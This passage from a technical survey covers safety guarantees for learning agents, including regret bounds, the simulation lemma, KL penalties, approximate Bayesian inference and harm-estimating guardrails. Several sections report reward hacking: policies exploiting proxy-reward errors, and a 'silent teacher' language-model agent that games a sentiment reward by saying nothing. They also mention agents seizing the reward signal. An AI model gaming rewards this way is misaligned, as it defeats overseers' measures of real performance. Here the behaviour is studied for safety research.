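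The safety theorem holds at every step from the first, with certainty instead of high probability, as long as L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the event's complexity in bits. The constant C depends on the programming language used to define the prior, and the larger it is, the fewer events the theorem covers. With L at 2^20, the theorem covers events of up to 10 bits if C is 10, and no events if C is 20 or more.

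C is unknown, but it reflects the length of a program that simulates an ordinary world while checking for E, so someone could estimate it by choosing a language, writing the program and counting its bits. K(E) is harder to estimate because nobody can count the bits of a detector for a catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

The expected number of handovers for safety is bounded, but the bound can be large. With L at 2^20, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1,000-bit world, it is about 73 billion over the agent's whole life. That is negligible compared with 10^44 steps, but the bound applies only to the total, so the handovers could take up nearly all of the first 73 billion steps.

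### What a vacuous bound shows

A vacuous bound is true even of a perfect agent, so it is not evidence that an agent performs badly. The large term in the Golden Handcuffs bound comes from the part of the proof that covers the time after a mentor's stretch of control ends. This part allows for an agent that expects a reward of −L at every later step. An agent with long experience of ordinary rewards would not normally expect this, so its real shortfall may be far smaller. To establish that, someone would have to prove a tighter theorem or measure the shortfall in a working approximation.

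Lower bounds show how much room there is for improvement. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some environment makes the expected regret at least 0.015·√(DSAT), provided that S, A, D and T are large enough. With 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 30, 13,500 steps are therefore too few for any algorithm to bring its expected average regret below 0.01 in every such environment. UCRL2's own bound reaches 0.01 only after about 1.6 × 10^15 steps, roughly 10^11 times as many, and the number actually needed could be anywhere between the two. Later algorithms have upper bounds that match the lower bound except for constants and logarithms, so UCRL2's bound is much looser than it has to be. The password game's trillion states remain a real obstacle, because the lower bound also grows with S.

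These are all worst-case bounds, so the hardest environment of a given size determines their value. An instance-dependent bound uses a feature of the agent's particular environment. Jaksch and colleagues give one for UCRL2 that depends on the gap g, the difference in average reward between the best policy and the next best. Its main term is 34²D²S²A·ln(T)/g, which grows with ln(T) instead of √T.

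In the 20-state world with a gap of 0.1, this term puts average regret after 10^15 steps at about 0.00006, compared with 0.0026 from the worst-case bound. With a gap of 0.0001, it gives 0.06, so the worst-case bound is tighter. A small gap makes the best policy hard to identify but also reduces the regret from choosing the second-best one, and the logarithmic bound accounts only for the first effect. Designers also usually cannot calculate the bound before switching an agent on, because the gap is a property of an environment that nobody has explored yet.

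### Finite-time bounds for environments with traps

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in general environments, except bounds on how well the agents predict. They noted that traps make ordinary regret bounds impossible in such environments. The 2026 Golden Handcuffs bound is possible only because it does not count the lasting harm from earlier mistakes.

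Plaut and colleagues count all the reward lost to a trap, and their 2025 theorem is the strongest recent result that does so. They know of only two earlier papers that use outside help to bound lost reward in environments with traps, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues, both from 2019. Those bounds require a finite number of states and grow in proportion to that number, and the one from Maillard and colleagues is instance-dependent. The 2025 bound is worst-case and allows infinitely many states.

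It is also very loose. Plaut and colleagues state it only up to a constant factor, so any calculation has to guess at some values. If that factor is 1, and so are the constants for how quickly risk varies between similar states and how concentrated the states are, average regret is at most

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}\,(d\ln T+1)$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and d is the VC dimension of the mentor's class of policies. With d = 10 and two dimensions, the bound is vacuous until about 2 × 10^15 steps. With ten dimensions, it is vacuous until about 10^71.

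The bound on the total added risk of catastrophe shrinks at the same rate. The agent's settings depend on the planned length of the run, and a longer run is safer as a whole because it lets the agent ask the mentor more questions. But in ten dimensions, halving the bound requires a run at least four million times as long.

These numbers are so large because covering a space with many dimensions takes many examples, not because of traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite-state environments in which every mistake is recoverable, has exactly the same exponent. The agent that Plaut and colleagues study starts with no data and learns only by asking, so it has to ask the mentor about every region it might visit. They expect that giving the agent a set of recorded examples before it starts could improve the bounds significantly.

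## Do small errors in an agent's model cause only small losses of safety?

The theorems so far mostly assume that the agent calculates exactly, but a real agent plans with a model that is slightly wrong. A classic result called the simulation lemma, introduced by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, limits the resulting loss of reward. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the tightest possible version of this bound.

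### The simulation lemma

Run the same policy in the real environment and in the agent's model of it, with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that in every state, the model's reward is off by at most ε_R. Suppose also that its probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε_P in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. If ε_P is 0.001, the model puts at most one part in 2,000 of the probability on the wrong next states. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the policy really earns from state s, and V̂(s) the total that the model predicts. Then

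$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof bounds D, the largest error in the model's total from any state. The total from a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average total from the next state. The model's immediate reward is wrong by at most ε_R. Its next-state distribution misplaces at most ε_P/2 of the probability, and the totals from two states differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so this adds an error of at most γε_P/(2(1−γ)). The totals being averaged are themselves wrong by at most D, which adds at most γD. So D ≤ ε_R + γε_P/(2(1−γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

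With ε_P = 0.001 and no reward error, the bound is about 5% of the maximum total reward at γ = 0.99 and 50% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9999 it is 500%, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 100%.

Lobel and Parr point out that this proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions. At least a fraction 1−ε_P/2 of that overlap remains after each step, which lowers the three figures to 4.7%, 33% and 83%.

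These limits cannot be improved, because a simple example reaches them. In one environment, a state gives reward 1 forever. The other is identical except that each step has a probability of ε_P/2 of moving the agent to a trap, a state that gives reward 0 forever. The lemma is symmetric in the two environments, so the second could be the real one and the first the agent's model, which makes overlooking a trap the most damaging small error.

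An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice the prediction error, since the model may overrate the policy the agent picks and underrate the best one. The loss shrinks smoothly as the model improves, but the model's error has to be small compared with 1−γ. To keep the prediction error below 1% at γ = 0.999, ε_P has to be at most about 0.00002.

A small loss of value can come with a large loss of safety. In the first section's example, a small error in one probability lowered the agent's expected value by only 0.02 but exposed it to a 12% chance of ruin. The agent was choosing between two plans of similar value, and the lemma does not limit how much such plans can differ in other ways.

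The overlap argument also implies that, for a fixed policy, the model's estimate of the chance of ruin within T steps is off by at most 1−(1−ε_P/2)^T. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 39 percentage points at ε_P = 0.001 and one point at ε_P = 0.00002. If an agent rejects every plan whose predicted chance of ruin exceeds a fixed limit, its real risk can exceed that limit by no more than this bound, but an agent that trades risk against reward has no such guarantee.

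### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

The lemma applies only if its error bounds hold for every action in every state. Engineers usually measure average error instead, on data that some other policy collected. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for this case, with an extra term for how far the new policy diverges from the one that collected the data. A derivation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows why the extra term is needed. The error in a policy's predicted value is the discounted sum of the one-step errors along the path that this policy takes in the real environment, so accuracy elsewhere doesn't reduce it.

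Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The data come from many separate runs by a careful operator, who takes b once in 100,000 steps. A model is perfect except that it predicts a reward of 1 forever after b. Its average L1 error is 2/100,000, or 0.00002. If that were the error in every state, a planner using the model could lose at most about 2% of the maximum value at γ = 0.999. But the model predicts more reward from b than from a, so the planner takes b on its first move and gets 0 from then on.

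The operator would rarely run into this error, but the planner finds it immediately, because overestimating an action's value leads the planner to choose it. More search makes this worse. If a model is accurate about 9,999 plans but greatly overestimates one bad plan, a random choice will almost certainly avoid the bad plan, while a perfect optimizer will always choose it.

Learned reward functions have the same weakness. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study proxy rewards, which stand in for a true reward that designers cannot write down. In their traffic simulation, the true goal is to minimize total commute time and the proxy is average speed. The two are well correlated under ordinary driving. When they trained a policy to maximize the proxy, the correlation broke down and the policy did worse on the true reward than the ordinary driving policy it was meant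 to improve. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model from human feedback. They also find that in many realistic cases the gap between the proxy and the true reward can be arbitrarily large in some states, whereas some earlier work assumed a fixed bound on the gap everywhere, as the simulation lemma does with ε_R.

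They also prove that a suitable penalty restores a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the ordinary policy, called the base policy, and let g be the new policy's improvement on the proxy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the true reward improves by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. For each state-action pair, it divides the squared difference between the two policies' visiting frequencies by the base policy's frequency, then sums the results. Dividing by the base frequency makes χ² large when the new policy often visits pairs that the base policy rarely visits. Suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy spends a tenth of its time on a pair that the base policy visits once in a million steps. Then χ² is about 10,000, and the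 proxy has to improve by 44 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any real improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

The guarantee requires knowing r or a lower bound on it. It also applies to average true reward, so it protects against a rare catastrophe only if the true reward penalizes that catastrophe heavily enough.

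### Staying close to a trusted policy

A more common penalty in training language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base policy. It is the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the base policy never takes an action, a new policy that might take it has infinite KL divergence, so any finite limit rules it out. If the base policy takes the action once in a billion times, a new policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. But under a limit of 1 nat, the new policy can still take it about 6% of the time.

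This weakness matters most when a few outcomes have enormous errors in their reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the base policy. For example, if the probability of a reward above x is 1/x², rewards above a million have a probability of 10^−12. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If the extreme rewards are all errors, the new policy may be no more useful than the base policy.

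By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty eventually yields as much true quality as desired. The researchers tested open-source reward models that looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Designers can also prevent the failure that heavy-tailed errors cause by using a bounded reward, such as one between 0 and 1.

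Even with a bounded reward, a problem remains because the base policy is only an approximation. Designers would like to keep an agent close to a trusted human, but all they have is a model that predicts what the human would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can stay close to the predictor and still be far from the human. Suppose the human never presses a certain button and the predictor gives pressing it a probability of 0.1%. The human's KL divergence from the predictor is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the predictor has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human. Training a predictor controls only the human's divergence from the predictor.

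Cohen and colleagues find that a problem remains even with the ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction applied to the human's behaviour. It arises from altered programs like the spoiled copies that make the Golden Handcuffs agent cautious. Let E be an event that has never happened. Every program in the mixture has an altered copy that switches, once E happens, to pursuing the agent's reward almost optimally. The copy is longer by Δ bits, which cover the code for recognizing E, calculating the reward and searching for a good policy. Data from before E cannot distinguish the copy from the original.

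After E happens, at least 2^−Δ of the mixture's weight is therefore on models that predict the human will start maximizing the agent's reward. The agent can then maximize its reward for a total penalty of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, so here the copies let it abandon human behaviour with only a small penalty.

This amount counts against the agent's budget only once, however long the agent goes on to act. If Δ is 100, the amount is 69 nats, and a budget of 0.0001 nats per step would cover it over a million steps, since the total would be 100 nats. More data on the human barely helps. It can only reduce the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road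 conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem implies danger only if near-maximal reward is itself bad, for example because the agent can get it by seizing control of the reward signal. The theorem is also about an incomputable predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model.

### The silent teacher

The base policy was Mixtral, an open-weight model. The agent was trained to play a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a separate sentiment model rated how positive the student sounded, which determined the agent's reward, between 0 and 1. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The network's design capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

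With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges let the agent fit in more of these rewards. It switched from double to single spacing for the same reason. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time.

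An agent can stay within 10 nats of the base policy while always showing a behaviour that the base policy would show in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, as the agent did. So the agent was probably more than 10 nats from real human conversation, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base policy, which models that conversation. A language model acting as judge preferred the base policy's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

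Cohen and colleagues also made the conversations longer without increasing the total budget, which lowered the budget per token. Silence became more common with a total budget of 20 nats and stayed about as common with 10. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a related failure in more recent training, in which a KL penalty does little to stop a model from collapsing onto a few shortcuts if the reference model already produces them sometimes.

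The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push a predictor into simple, inhuman behaviour at little penalty. It does not test whether near-optimal behaviour incurs little penalty because it is simple to describe, since the behaviour in the experiment was silence, which is simple for reasons other than being near-optimal. The silence was also rude rather than catastrophic.

### Don't do anything I mightn't do

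The proposed remedy changes the direction of the predictor's errors. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the predictor relies on the worst case among its most probable models. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models of the human assigns to it. Suppose there are two such models. One assigns a probability of 0.7 to replying, 0.3 to waiting and 0 to deleting a file. The other assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The minimums are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9, so the predictor asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

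If the true model of the human is in the set, the predictor can greatly underestimate the probability of an action but never overestimates it. An agent within 10 nats of the predictor is therefore also within 10 nats of the human, and will never do anything the human would never do.

A parameter α controls how improbable a model must be before the predictor drops it. With probability at least 1−δ, the predictor keeps the true model forever if α is less than δ times that model's prior weight. For a prior weight of 0.01 and 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.0001. A smaller α keeps more models, which lowers the minimums taken over them and makes requests for help more frequent. The cubed probability of asking for help has a finite sum over all time, so the probability could fall as t^(−0.4), for example, and still be 0.4% at step one million.

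Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this predictor for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a start, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far an agent can exceed human performance.

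### Planning against a set of models

The same idea works for models of the world. An agent can plan for the worst case over a set of models that contains the truth, instead of relying on a single model's error being small. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, builds learning on such sets. Each hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over what might follow each action. The environment may follow any distribution in the set, and which one it follows may depend on what the agent has done before. For example, a household robot's hypothesis might predict precisely how a cup moves when pushed but give only a range of possibilities for what people in the room might do. Realizability then requires only that what some hypothesis does predict is true, even if it leaves much of the world undescribed.

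*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that agents can learn with hypotheses of this kind. It measures regret against the highest reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. For example, if the hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.7 from one action and nothing from the others, the agent's average reward has to approach at least 0.7, even in a hostile environment.

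One of their algorithms predicts with a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if that hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when the forecasts of reward are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning forever. The forecasting error in each round is a squared distance of at most 1. With a million hypotheses, the total error stays below about 19 with 99% confidence, however long the algorithm runs.

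For environments with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, then with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 3.2 million episodes. The setting also has each episode start afresh. If a trap could outlast its episode, a true hypothesis would have to allow for ruin in every later episode, so it would guarantee almost no reward.

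Their algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first fast learner for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear and the actions and outcomes each form a ball. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T^(2/3) to this rate. Small generalizations, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard. With a simplex, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find its best action unless P = NP.

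### What pessimism costs

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured how much reward it gives up by being cautious. The agent chooses repeatedly between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worst, while an ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a definite probability.

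| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's prior for risky | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Pessimism reduces the loss by 600 when the Bayesian prior is badly wrong and increases it by 39 when the prior is right. By these medians, pessimism is worthwhile if the chance of such a mistake is above roughly 6%. But a loss of 39.6 is almost as large as the loss from choosing the worse arm every time, so in safe worlds the agent gives up nearly everything it could have gained.

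In another test by Aryal and colleagues, an unknown mechanism resets each arm's probability of reward at every step, within a fixed range for that arm. The agent always pulls the arm with the higher minimum, even if the other arm has given better rewards throughout. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because an adversary could make an arm look attractive and then lower its reward. An agent with a uniform prior would choose the same arm, so the test shows an advantage only over badly chosen priors.

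The drawbacks of worst-case planning grow with the set of models it considers. If the set contains every model within an L1 distance of 0.001 of the agent's best estimate, the planner can assume an extra one-in-2,000 chance of ruin at each step. At γ = 0.999, this shortens the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to 667. If the set allows immediate ruin after every action, all actions have the same worst case and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

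### When safety degrades gradually

An approximation can be expected to lose safety by degrees under the following conditions:

- The error is small in every state that the agent can reach, or on the paths that its final policy actually takes. A low average on data from another policy is not enough.
- The error per step is small compared with 1−γ, or with one divided by the number of steps over which the agent has to stay safe.
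- The agent limits the chance of ruin directly, or its reward makes ruin so costly that a small loss of value cannot conceal it.
- If safety comes from staying close to a trusted policy, the agent's model of that policy does not overestimate the probability of dangerous actions.
- If the agent plans against a set of models, the set contains the truth and leaves at least one action with an acceptable worst case.

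## Does approximate Bayesian reasoning keep the guarantees of exact reasoning?

Most of the agents described so far get their models of the world by Bayesian updating, which a real machine can carry out only approximately. Exact updating has a strong guarantee. A Bayesian predictor mixes the predictions of all its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to any sequence of data is at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. Taking logarithms and splitting the result into single steps gives

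$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t,\xi_t)\big]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where μ_t is the true distribution of the observation at step t and ξ_t is the predicted one. The error at each step is the KL divergence between them, in nats.

If w is 2^−20, about one in a million, the expected total error is at most 13.9 nats, however long the predictor runs. A forecast that misjudges the probability of an event by more than 0.1 has an error of at least 0.02 nats, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most 693. The bound holds even if observations are not independent, but it requires w to be above zero and covers only predictions of what the agent actually observes.

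### What approximation does to the weight

Sampling methods replace the full list of hypotheses with a random selection. A hypothesis of weight w appears in a sample of M hypotheses with probability 1−(1−w)^M. If the true hypothesis is in the sample, its weight there is at least 1/M and the bound holds with that weight. Otherwise its weight is zero and the bound is infinite. The sampled weight equals the original weight on average over many samples, but the guarantee depends on the logarithm of the weight in the agent's single sample.

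Variational inference approximates the exact posterior P with a distribution Q from a family that is easy to compute with, usually by minimizing KL(Q, P). Removing a hypothesis of weight w from P and rescaling the rest gives a divergence of −ln(1−w), which is almost exactly w when w is small. The method can therefore delete a one-in-a-million hypothesis while adding only about a millionth of a nat to the divergence. The same deletion would make KL(P, Q) infinite.

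Amortized inference trains a neural network on many simulated problems so that it can answer a new one in a single pass. The simulator draws a hypothesis from the prior for each problem, so a hypothesis with prior weight 2^−20 has about a 91% chance of never appearing in 100,000 training problems. The network may still handle that hypothesis correctly if it resembles others in the training data, but its prior weight w no longer guarantees this.

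A less drastic approximation does less damage. If it never reduces any prior weight by more than a factor of 2, and the updating is exact from then on, the bound rises by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Fresh errors at every step are more serious. If each new prediction may understate the probability of what happens by a factor of up to 1.0001, the bound grows by 0.0001 nats per step, so it no longer guarantees that the average error per step goes to zero. After about 139,000 steps, these understatements account for more than half of the bound.

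### A danger that the sample misses

Suppose an action gains 0.5 unless a certain danger is real, in which case it loses a million. Doing nothing gives 0. The agent has seen no evidence about the danger, so the danger still has its prior weight of 2^−20. The expected loss from the danger is 10^6/2^20, or about 0.95. The action's expected value is therefore about −0.45, and an agent that reasons exactly does nothing.

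An approximate agent draws 10,000 hypotheses from the same distribution. In 99% of cases the sample misses the danger, so the agent values the action at 0.5 and takes it. Its belief about the danger is then wrong by less than a millionth, which is negligible by almost any measure of accuracy. In the other 1% of cases, the danger usually appears once in the sample and gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the agent expects a loss of 100, about 105 times the correct figure.

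The agent needs 4.8 million samples to include the danger with 99% probability, and about 105 million to estimate its weight to within about 10%. Each extra bit in the danger's description doubles both numbers. More experience does not help if the danger's predictions match those of the ordinary world until it occurs, as with the spoiled copies that the Golden Handcuffs agent relies on. Ordinary approximations save computation by discarding tiny weights, but safety arguments of this kind depend on multiplying a tiny weight by an enormous loss.

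One remedy is to sample hypotheses in proportion to weight times stakes, instead of weight alone, and then correct for the difference. In the example, the danger would make up about two-thirds of the draws. This requires knowing where the large losses are, so it helps with dangers that someone has already described or that a search can find.

If an approximation can at most halve a weight, the designers can restore the original margin by doubling the loss. Without that correction, the expected loss in the example could fall to 0.48, and the agent would act.

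### Thompson sampling with a slightly wrong posterior

Approximate beliefs also affect what an agent learns next, because they influence which actions it tries. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards. At each step, Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from the posterior and picks the arm that is best under that hypothesis. With exact inference and standard assumptions, its regret over T steps grows no faster than about √T.

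They measure the error of the approximation by the α-divergence,

$$D_\alpha(P,Q)=\frac{1-\int p^{\alpha}q^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

where p and q are the densities of the exact posterior P and the approximation Q. It approaches KL(P, Q) as α goes to 1 and KL(Q, P) as α goes to 0. They ask whether regret still grows more slowly than T if the divergence stays below some small ε at every step.

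For every α above 0, approximate Bayesian reasoning may lose the guarantees of exact reasoning. The proof constructs an approximation that, at every step, shifts a little probability from hypotheses where arm 1 is best to hypotheses where arm 2 is best. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent can choose the wrong arm at least 0.995% of the time forever. If the arms differ by 0.1 in average reward, the regret is about 1,000 over a million steps.

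For α below 1, the agent may explore too little. Suppose arm 1 is better, but the prior gives arm 2 a 99% probability of being better. An approximation that deletes the other 1% has a KL(Q, P) of only 0.01 nats, but an agent using it always chooses arm 2. If pulling arm 2 reveals nothing about which arm is better, the 99% probability never changes, so the same deletion has the same small error at every later step. An exact Thompson sampler would try arm 1 about once in 100 steps and soon learn that it is better.

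Phan and colleagues prove that forced exploration fixes the second failure when α is 0 or less. The agent picks a random arm with a probability that falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite. With a probability of 1/t at step t, for example, the agent makes about 14 random choices in a million steps. Exploring this way gives the posterior enough data to concentrate on the best arm. A bound on KL(Q, P), even a large one, then forces the approximation to concentrate there too. The theorem gives no rate, and no such fix exists for α above 0.

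They found the same pattern in simulations. In a two-armed problem, one approximation multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5 and another by 0.3, and both had higher regret than exact sampling over 100 steps. Forced exploration helped the narrow approximation but not the wide one. With 50 arms, forced exploration also helped variational inference and ensemble sampling, which uses a small set of models in place of a posterior.

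In an environment with traps, this repair is as dangerous as the endless exploration of asymptotically optimal agents.

### Samplers that keep their regret bounds

The constructions by Phan and colleagues allow an error that never shrinks. In *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) show that a suitably designed approximate sampler can achieve regret that grows with the logarithm of T, as exact sampling does. They use a Langevin sampler, which starts with a guess at the unknown parameters, then repeatedly moves the guess toward higher posterior probability and adds random noise. Their version starts each round from the previous round's sample, so it needs only a fixed number of moves per round.

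The theorem requires smooth, log-concave distributions, which have a single peak. It therefore doesn't cover the earlier example, where the danger that was lost is typically a second, tiny peak far from the main one. A sampler that moves in small steps from the main peak could take an extremely long time to find the second.

Later work reduces the computation. *Accelerating Approximate Thompson Sampling with Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo* (2024) gives a method whose number of moves per round grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. The method of Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, needs only one move per new reward and stores no history. With K arms and T rounds, its regret grows as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, again under log-concavity and smoothness. The proof tracks how far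 the agent's estimate is from the true parameters but does not bound the estimate's distance from the posterior at each round. An algorithm can therefore have a good regret bound without closely imitating exact Bayesian inference.

Another approach bounds the error in both directions. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) studies arms whose rewards are 0 or 1. Its algorithm picks arms by an optimistic estimate of their value, and keeps regret near √T if the sum of KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) is bounded. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends this to arms whose rewards depend linearly on known features, and shows that bounding two suitable α-divergences preserves the rate of regret, while bounding only one does not. Both directions matter because KL(P,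 Q) limits how much probability the approximation can remove, and KL(Q, P) limits how much it can add.

Neither approach guarantees that small weights stay accurate. An approximation could shrink a hypothesis of weight 2^−20 by a factor of e^1000, which in practice deletes it, and the two KL divergences would still add up to less than 0.001 nats. This hardly matters for regret in a bandit, where every mistake is recoverable, but it changes the decision in the example with a loss of a million.

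Guarantees are less common in full reinforcement learning, where actions change later states. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) notes that approximate samplers generally lack regret bounds in this setting. It gives a regret bound for Langevin sampling when the posterior satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, a weaker condition than strong log-concavity.

### Bounding the probability of harm

An agent could also use its posterior to veto dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The guardrail bases its estimate on a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, because the true theory may have too little posterior weight to have much effect on an average over all theories. Yoshua Bengio has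 since pursued a related design called Scientist AI.

If observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. The guardrail can then choose the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations, the true probability of harm never exceeds that theory's prediction, but they do not say how many observations this takes.

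An agent's observations are not independent, because its own behaviour changes as it learns. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that, under exact updating, a true theory with prior weight w keeps a posterior weight above δw forever with probability at least 1−δ. This holds because 1 divided by the posterior weight does not rise on average, so it is unlikely ever to grow by a large factor. In the same way, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 100.

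This implies that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of any theory's posterior weight and its predicted probability of harm, divided by δw. The bound is often useless because it exceeds 1. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a theory that has a posterior weight of 0.01 and predicts a 10% chance of harm makes the bound at least 2.

A better bound comes from ranking theories by posterior weight and keeping each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. As with the cautious predictor of human behaviour in the previous section, setting α below δw keeps the true theory in the set with probability at least 1−δ. When the true theory is in the set, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any theory in the set predicts. In the same example, the bound is 10% if no theory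 in the set predicts a higher probability.

Covering less likely theories makes the set much larger. If the true theory has a prior weight of 2^−20 and the designers want 99% confidence, α has to be below about 10^−8. When the leading theory has a tenth of the posterior weight, the set could contain up to 240 million theories. Any action the agent considers may well be harmful according to at least one of them.

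Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an "exploding bandit" with ten arms and 1,024 equally likely theories, few enough for exact inference. Each arm gives a noisy reward, and the bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so maximizing reward conflicts with avoiding an explosion. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few deaths but little reward. The agent died often when α was close to 1 because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives no protection here unless α is below 1/1,024, which is at the cautious end of the range. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted a 10% risk of death per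 action, since the chance of death over 25 such actions is 93%.

These tests used an exact posterior. When the posterior is only an estimate, the bound depends on how far the estimate can understate the probability of the true theory. If it never does so by more than a factor of 10, making α ten times smaller restores the bound, provided that each theory's prediction of harm is still exact. The smaller α also makes the set of theories larger and leads to more rejected actions. If a sampler has left out the true theory, no choice of α will put it back in the set.

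Bengio and colleagues suggest using neural networks to estimate posteriors and to search for cautious theories quickly, but they note that approximating the set of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. Missing the most pessimistic theory in the search is also dangerous, because it lowers the estimated risk. They leave open how to correct for errors in a learned estimator and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in it.

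### How Bayesian are trained networks?

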